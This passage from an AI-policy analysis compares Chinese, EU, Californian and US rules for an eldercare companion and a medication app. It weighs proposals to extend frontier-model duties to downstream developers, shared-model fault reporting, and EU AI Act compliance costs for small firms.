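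Under the translated text, every user gets a reminder after each two hours of continuous use, though Latham & Watkins says this applies only to users who show signs of dependence. A provider must also assess the service's safety when it launches, including its protections for older people, and submit a report to the provincial internet regulator. App stores must check that the provider has done so. The regulator reviews these reports once a year, so this isn't approval before sale.

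Fines are low, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has been harmed. A provider would worry much more about an order to shut the service down. In the measures, the government also expressly encourages companionship services for older people.

### What nobody checks before the companion goes on sale

Before launching the companion in Germany, its maker would have to analyse its risks, assess its data processing and build in the AI notice. For California, the maker would have to publish a suicide protocol and remove anything implying that the companion has a clinical licence. Only China would require the maker to send a safety report to an authority. The maker could meet all these requirements without finding out how well the companion looks after its users.

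Families probably rely most on the companion's alerts. Suppose 10,000 residents use it, 200 of them decline seriously in a year, and it detects 70% of those cases. Sixty families are then told that all is well when it isn't, and some will visit less often as a result. None of these laws sets a minimum detection rate for the companion or the wristband, or requires their makers to publish one. If a maker advertises a rate, the FTC can ask for the evidence.

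Ordinary advice also goes unchecked. A resident may ask the companion whether she can take a bath when she feels dizzy, or what to do about a beeping carbon monoxide alarm. Frontier developers' tests for catastrophic risk don't cover such questions, and no notified body or FDA reviewer will ask about them. The Product Liability Directive gives the maker a financial reason to test the companion's answers, but only if injured people sue. An 88-year-old woman who lives alone may not connect her fall in the bath with the companion's advice, and after her death her family may never see the conversation.

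Slow harms are the least likely to lead to a claim. If a resident talks to the companion for five hours a day, gradually stops going to the common room and is lonelier after a year, nobody could tell from her case alone whether the companion contributed or she was already withdrawing. A maker could test this by counting visits and outings over six months for residents who get the companion and similar residents on a waiting list. None of the European or American laws requires such a trial. China forbids providers to make replacing human contact a goal, but its safety assessment doesn't require a trial either.

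An update could also change the voice and manner of a companion that a resident has talked to every day for two years, or the companion could disappear because its company goes bankrupt. China's measures require advance notice, where possible, when a service closes, but they don't require a replacement or that anyone help the resident cope with the loss.

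## Arguments over extending frontier rules downstream

Giving app makers some of the duties that frontier developers already have could help remedy the lack of checks on products such as the companion. Hardly anyone proposes copying those duties in full. People disagree about whether companies that modify models should have some of them, whether rules on models are useful at all, and how much more regulation small firms can handle.

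### Keeping frontier rules with the developers

The case for leaving the rules where they are is that the harms they target are rare and very large, that only a handful of companies can cause them, and that extra duties would cost small app makers money without making anyone safer. California's legislators reasoned this way in SB 53. Their findings, which AGORA archives, name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers, and express a wish to spare smaller companies. Even this narrow bill met opposition. The California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among its supporters and two technology industry groups among its opponents, with three more groups opposed unless legislators amended it.

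Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would tie the rules even more closely to a few large companies. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier and suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They argue that many dangers come from how a company behaves, such as guarding an algorithmic secret badly or failing to vet its staff. They also consider training computation a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

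A spending test would remove the doubt about how state law treats fine-tuning. The companion's maker, which spent about $700 on its training run, would be outside the rules. The pharmacy chain with $100 billion in revenue would also be outside them, unless it started spending a billion dollars a year on AI research.

The premise that extending the rules would add cost without benefit holds up well for the medication app. If SB 53's heavier duties applied to its maker, the company would have to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Most of it would be empty, because the company has no weights to protect and can't see how the supplier trained the model. Testing for loss of control requires rare expertise. METR, which evaluates frontier models, pays research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. One such salary would take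 roughly a tenth of an app maker's €2 million turnover, and the new employee's work would not uncover the mistake about ibuprofen.

The premise that only a few companies matter is weaker. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that training ever-larger models took so much computing power and energy that governments could see who was doing it. Methods that need less of both could spread dangerous capabilities to companies nobody is watching. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that the California and New York laws may miss highly capable AI agents from smaller firms.

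Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could happen and admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They reply that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because some risks would remain distinctive to the most advanced systems. That is fair, but it leaves the models behind the frontier unaddressed. This is a reason to cover more companies that develop powerful models, but not a firm that sends drug questions to another company's model.

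### Duties for companies that modify models

A developer can train its model to refuse requests about chemical weapons, and another company can then undo that training. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, argue that rules for the original developer may fail for this reason. Modifications can also make a model more capable, and the original developer can't predict them all. The paper cites research in which most of the techniques studied improved a model's test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

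They compare three options:

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the companies that modify models | Authorities can act directly against a dangerous modification | Thousands of varied companies, many with little access to the model's workings |
| Make the original developers guard against modifications | Few companies to supervise, and many already take such steps | Developers may ban useful changes or monitor customers closely, and can't control downloaded weights |
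| Clarify liability law and publish voluntary guidance | No large new regime | Companies may ignore the guidance, and victims may struggle to prove fault |

Williams and colleagues recommend at least voluntary guidance, and duties on the original developers to consider how others might modify their models. They would regulate the modifiers only if monitoring showed a need. They are cautious partly because they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from a modified model.

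Another argument against extending the rules downstream is that regulators would have too many organisations to supervise. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows customers to modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, most of whom don't work on enforcement. Even if the office supervised only those 18,000 organisations and assigned all its staff to the task, each employee would be responsible for about 144.

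If direct regulation became necessary, Williams and colleagues would limit it to companies that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards in a significant way or have other reasons to believe the change could have created an unacceptable risk. These companies would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

These duties would almost certainly not apply to the medication app, because its maker uses the supplier's model unchanged and the proposal excludes such companies. The software around the model looks up drug labels, which doesn't weaken any safeguard, though someone could argue that it counts as a modification. New duties on the supplier might still affect the app. A supplier that had to watch for dangerous modifications might store conversations for longer, and Williams and colleagues themselves warn about the loss of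 privacy. For this app, the stored conversations would include people's prescriptions and their questions about overdoses.

The companion is a harder case, because its fine-tuning might weaken the model's safeguards without anyone noticing. A maker that tests for this and finds damage has to repair it or risk having to register, while a maker that never tests can say it didn't know. The condition about other reasons for concern only partly solves this problem, because a company that avoids testing will have fewer such reasons.

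A better duty would be to ask the model the same few hundred emergency questions before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. This would be cheap and would test for the harm residents are most likely to suffer. The duty would fit better in product-safety law than in a law about catastrophic risk.

### Regulating only uses

Some people would drop rules on models altogether. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that governments never regulated the basic protocols of the internet, and that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but does not regulate how companies make hammers. Laws on fraud, consumer protection and civil rights already apply to people who use AI. Perault argues that rules on development would burden start-ups without directly protecting consumers. Perault writes for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests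 in such start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur quoted in Willison (2024), similarly argues that a model's creator can't prevent every harmful use, any more than a web browser's developer can. But Howard wants regulation of high-risk uses, including healthcare, whereas Perault would rely mostly on enforcing existing law. Howard's approach could therefore mean more rules for the medication app, while Perault's probably wouldn't. If the EU adopted either approach and repealed its rules on models, the app's maker would lose its right to the supplier's documents and would have to bargain for them.

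The premise that harm depends on context is largely right for eldercare, where a wrong dose shown on a patient's phone is more dangerous than one shown on a pharmacist's screen. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) criticised the EU for focusing on a type of model and neglecting how companies deploy high-risk ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training, and that a model's users can rarely detect them. They also dispute that use-based rules are less burdensome, citing HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as healthcare. On their reading, a business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media,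 because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

### One fault in 300 health apps

A fault in a shared model is a harder case for the use-only position. Suppose 300 medication apps rent the same model, and each answers 1,000 dose questions a day. One answer in 10,000 is dangerous, so each app gives about three dangerous answers a month until the supplier updates the model and the rate doubles.

Each maker now has about six dangerous answers a month, assuming it finds them all. Even at the old rate of three a month, chance would produce six or more in about one month in twelve, so a maker has little reason to suspect the model. But across all 300 apps, the monthly total rises from 900 to 1,800. Chance normally moves a total of 900 by only about 30 (its square root), so anyone who saw all the cases together would recognise the problem immediately.

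No single product regulator receives reports from all the makers of these apps. European makers report to different national authorities, and many American ones may not have to report at all. Britain relies on existing sector regulators, but its government conceded in a 2023 White Paper that foundation models are unlikely to be "directly caught by any single regulator", as Teichmann notes.

Supporters of use-only regulation could reply that product regulators have handled shared components before. When airbag inflators made by Takata began to rupture, the American road-safety regulator coordinated recalls by 19 vehicle manufacturers. But that regulator also has authority over companies that make vehicle equipment, and used it against Takata. The FDA's quality rules bind the makers of finished devices and generally not their component suppliers. The airbag case therefore supports giving a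 health regulator some power over model suppliers, which would go beyond regulating uses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with financial products, which is a better comparison than the hammer. Nothing a drug company does after shipping a medicine normally makes it more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A model on a supplier's servers is more like the financial product, because one change can affect all 300 apps the same day. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that an attack on a widely used model could make countless systems malfunction, even if the model had no catastrophic capabilities.

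The shared fault defeats the claim that model-level rules add nothing, but it doesn't show that today's frontier laws are right. The state laws don't cover drug errors, and Article 55 of the AI Act helps only if the model is in the systemic-risk tier and the supplier hears about the injuries. A smaller change would help more. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already provide under the AI Act. If device reports also had to name the exact model version, the medication app's maker would have one more field to fill in, and investigators could compare all the reported cases. Cases from apps with no duty to report would still be missing.

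### Dividing duties by control and knowledge

Teichmann would keep duties on both models and uses, and divide them by four principles. A company should have more responsibility if it controls the relevant part of the system, can foresee the harm, benefits from the product, or has the expertise and access to prevent the harm. Wrong advice from the medication app can have several causes, and the principles don't always point to the same company:

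| Cause | Who controls it | Who can best foresee the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned something false about a drug | Supplier | App maker |
| The app retrieved an outdated label | App maker | App maker |
| The supplier tightened a filter, and the app stopped answering overdose questions | Supplier | App maker |
| A care home skipped the pharmacist's check that the instructions require | Care home | App maker and care home |

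The outdated label is easy to assign to the app maker, which controls the label and knows who will rely on it. The false drug fact is harder to assign, because the app maker knows that a patient may act on it but needs the supplier to correct the model, and the supplier may not know that the app exists. For unclear cases, Teichmann would ask who controls that part of the model and can fix it, which points to the supplier. The benefit principle is less useful here because both companies earn money from the answer. It may be a better guide to who should pay for the repair than to who should make it.

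Gardhouse and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a "many-hands problem", in which control, knowledge and responsibility are so scattered that nobody has a complete view of the risk. They argue that the AI Act expects app makers to manage risks using what suppliers disclose, and that this fails when the information comes late or lacks detail. The medication app's maker can test the model on 500 drugs and find errors on two. However sensibly the rules divide duties, the maker still can't inspect the model to find out why it made those errors or which other drugs have the same problem.

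Teichmann accepts that a company using a closed model over an API can't explain how the model works, and proposes making suppliers share more information. The AI Office would publish standard contract clauses requiring suppliers to tell app makers about newly discovered risks and help fix them. Suppliers of systemic-risk models would also track the most significant products built on those models so they could send warnings quickly, much as in a product recall.

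For the medication app, these warnings would be the most valuable change that any of the four positions offers. If one maker discovered that the model confused two similar drug names and told the supplier, the other 299 would find out within days instead of after their own users were hurt. The supplier would have to choose which customers needed each warning, because a maker that received 50 irrelevant notices a week would soon stop reading them. The scheme would work less well for the companion, because its maker downloaded the model and the developer may not know who that maker is.

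Warnings cover only known faults, so the app's maker would still need its own tests and a pharmacist to handle dose questions. Under device law, the maker answers for the whole product, though it would be reasonable to judge it on those precautions and hold the supplier responsible for hidden faults in the model. The maker can try to recover some of the cost from its supplier if their contract allows it.

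### What compliance costs a small firm

Proposals to add duties also face the objection that the EU already asks too much of small companies. The European AI Forum, which represents AI start-ups, argues in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) that the AI Act's timetable was too ambitious and that the technical standards would not be ready. Vera Lúcia Raposo contends in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Omnibus postponed the difficulties without solving them. Raposo argues that too few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once, and that uncertainty favours companies with "enough lawyers, money and time to navigate it".

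Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, puts less weight on the missing standards than on the member states' delay in setting up enforcement, because companies may show compliance in other ways. The law does allow this, but it is little help to a small firm. Without a standard, the medication app's maker has to work out for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for drug advice, and then persuade a notified body.

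None of these critics puts a figure on the burden. The best-known estimates date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies studied the costs for the European Commission's impact assessment. They split the duties into tasks, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied these by an average wage. Using this work, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. The study also estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to run it.

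The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent think tank receives money from technology companies, published a much higher estimate the same year. It calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. That is almost exactly the study's highest set-up cost plus one year of running costs. CEPS replied that only companies without an existing quality management system would face these costs.

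For a medication app maker with €2 million in turnover, the Commission's figures add up to at most €14,500, or 0.7% of turnover, while a cost of €400,000 would be 20%. The lower figure is closer to the real cost for a class IIa app, because device law already requires its maker to have a quality management system. But it is probably too low for a product built on a language model. If a pharmacist spent two minutes checking each of 30,000 test answers, the 1,000 hours of work would cost €50,000 at €50 an hour. Much of that expense arises because drug advice can be dangerous, and device law would require good evidence of safety even without the AI Act.

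The complaint is stronger for a start-up that sells a gait score with no medical purpose. If the score counts as biometric categorisation, the start-up could need a quality management system for the first time, which would cost several hundred thousand euros by the study's figures. The simplified quality rules should reduce this cost. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that only the very smallest companies could use them before the reform.

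How much they will save is unknown. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU aims to cut administrative burdens for such companies by at least 35% by 2029, but this is a target for all its reforms, not an estimate for the AI Act. An AI governance specialist quoted in 150sec's *EU's AI Omnibus signals shift from regulation to deployment* thinks it is too early to tell what the long-term financial effect will be.
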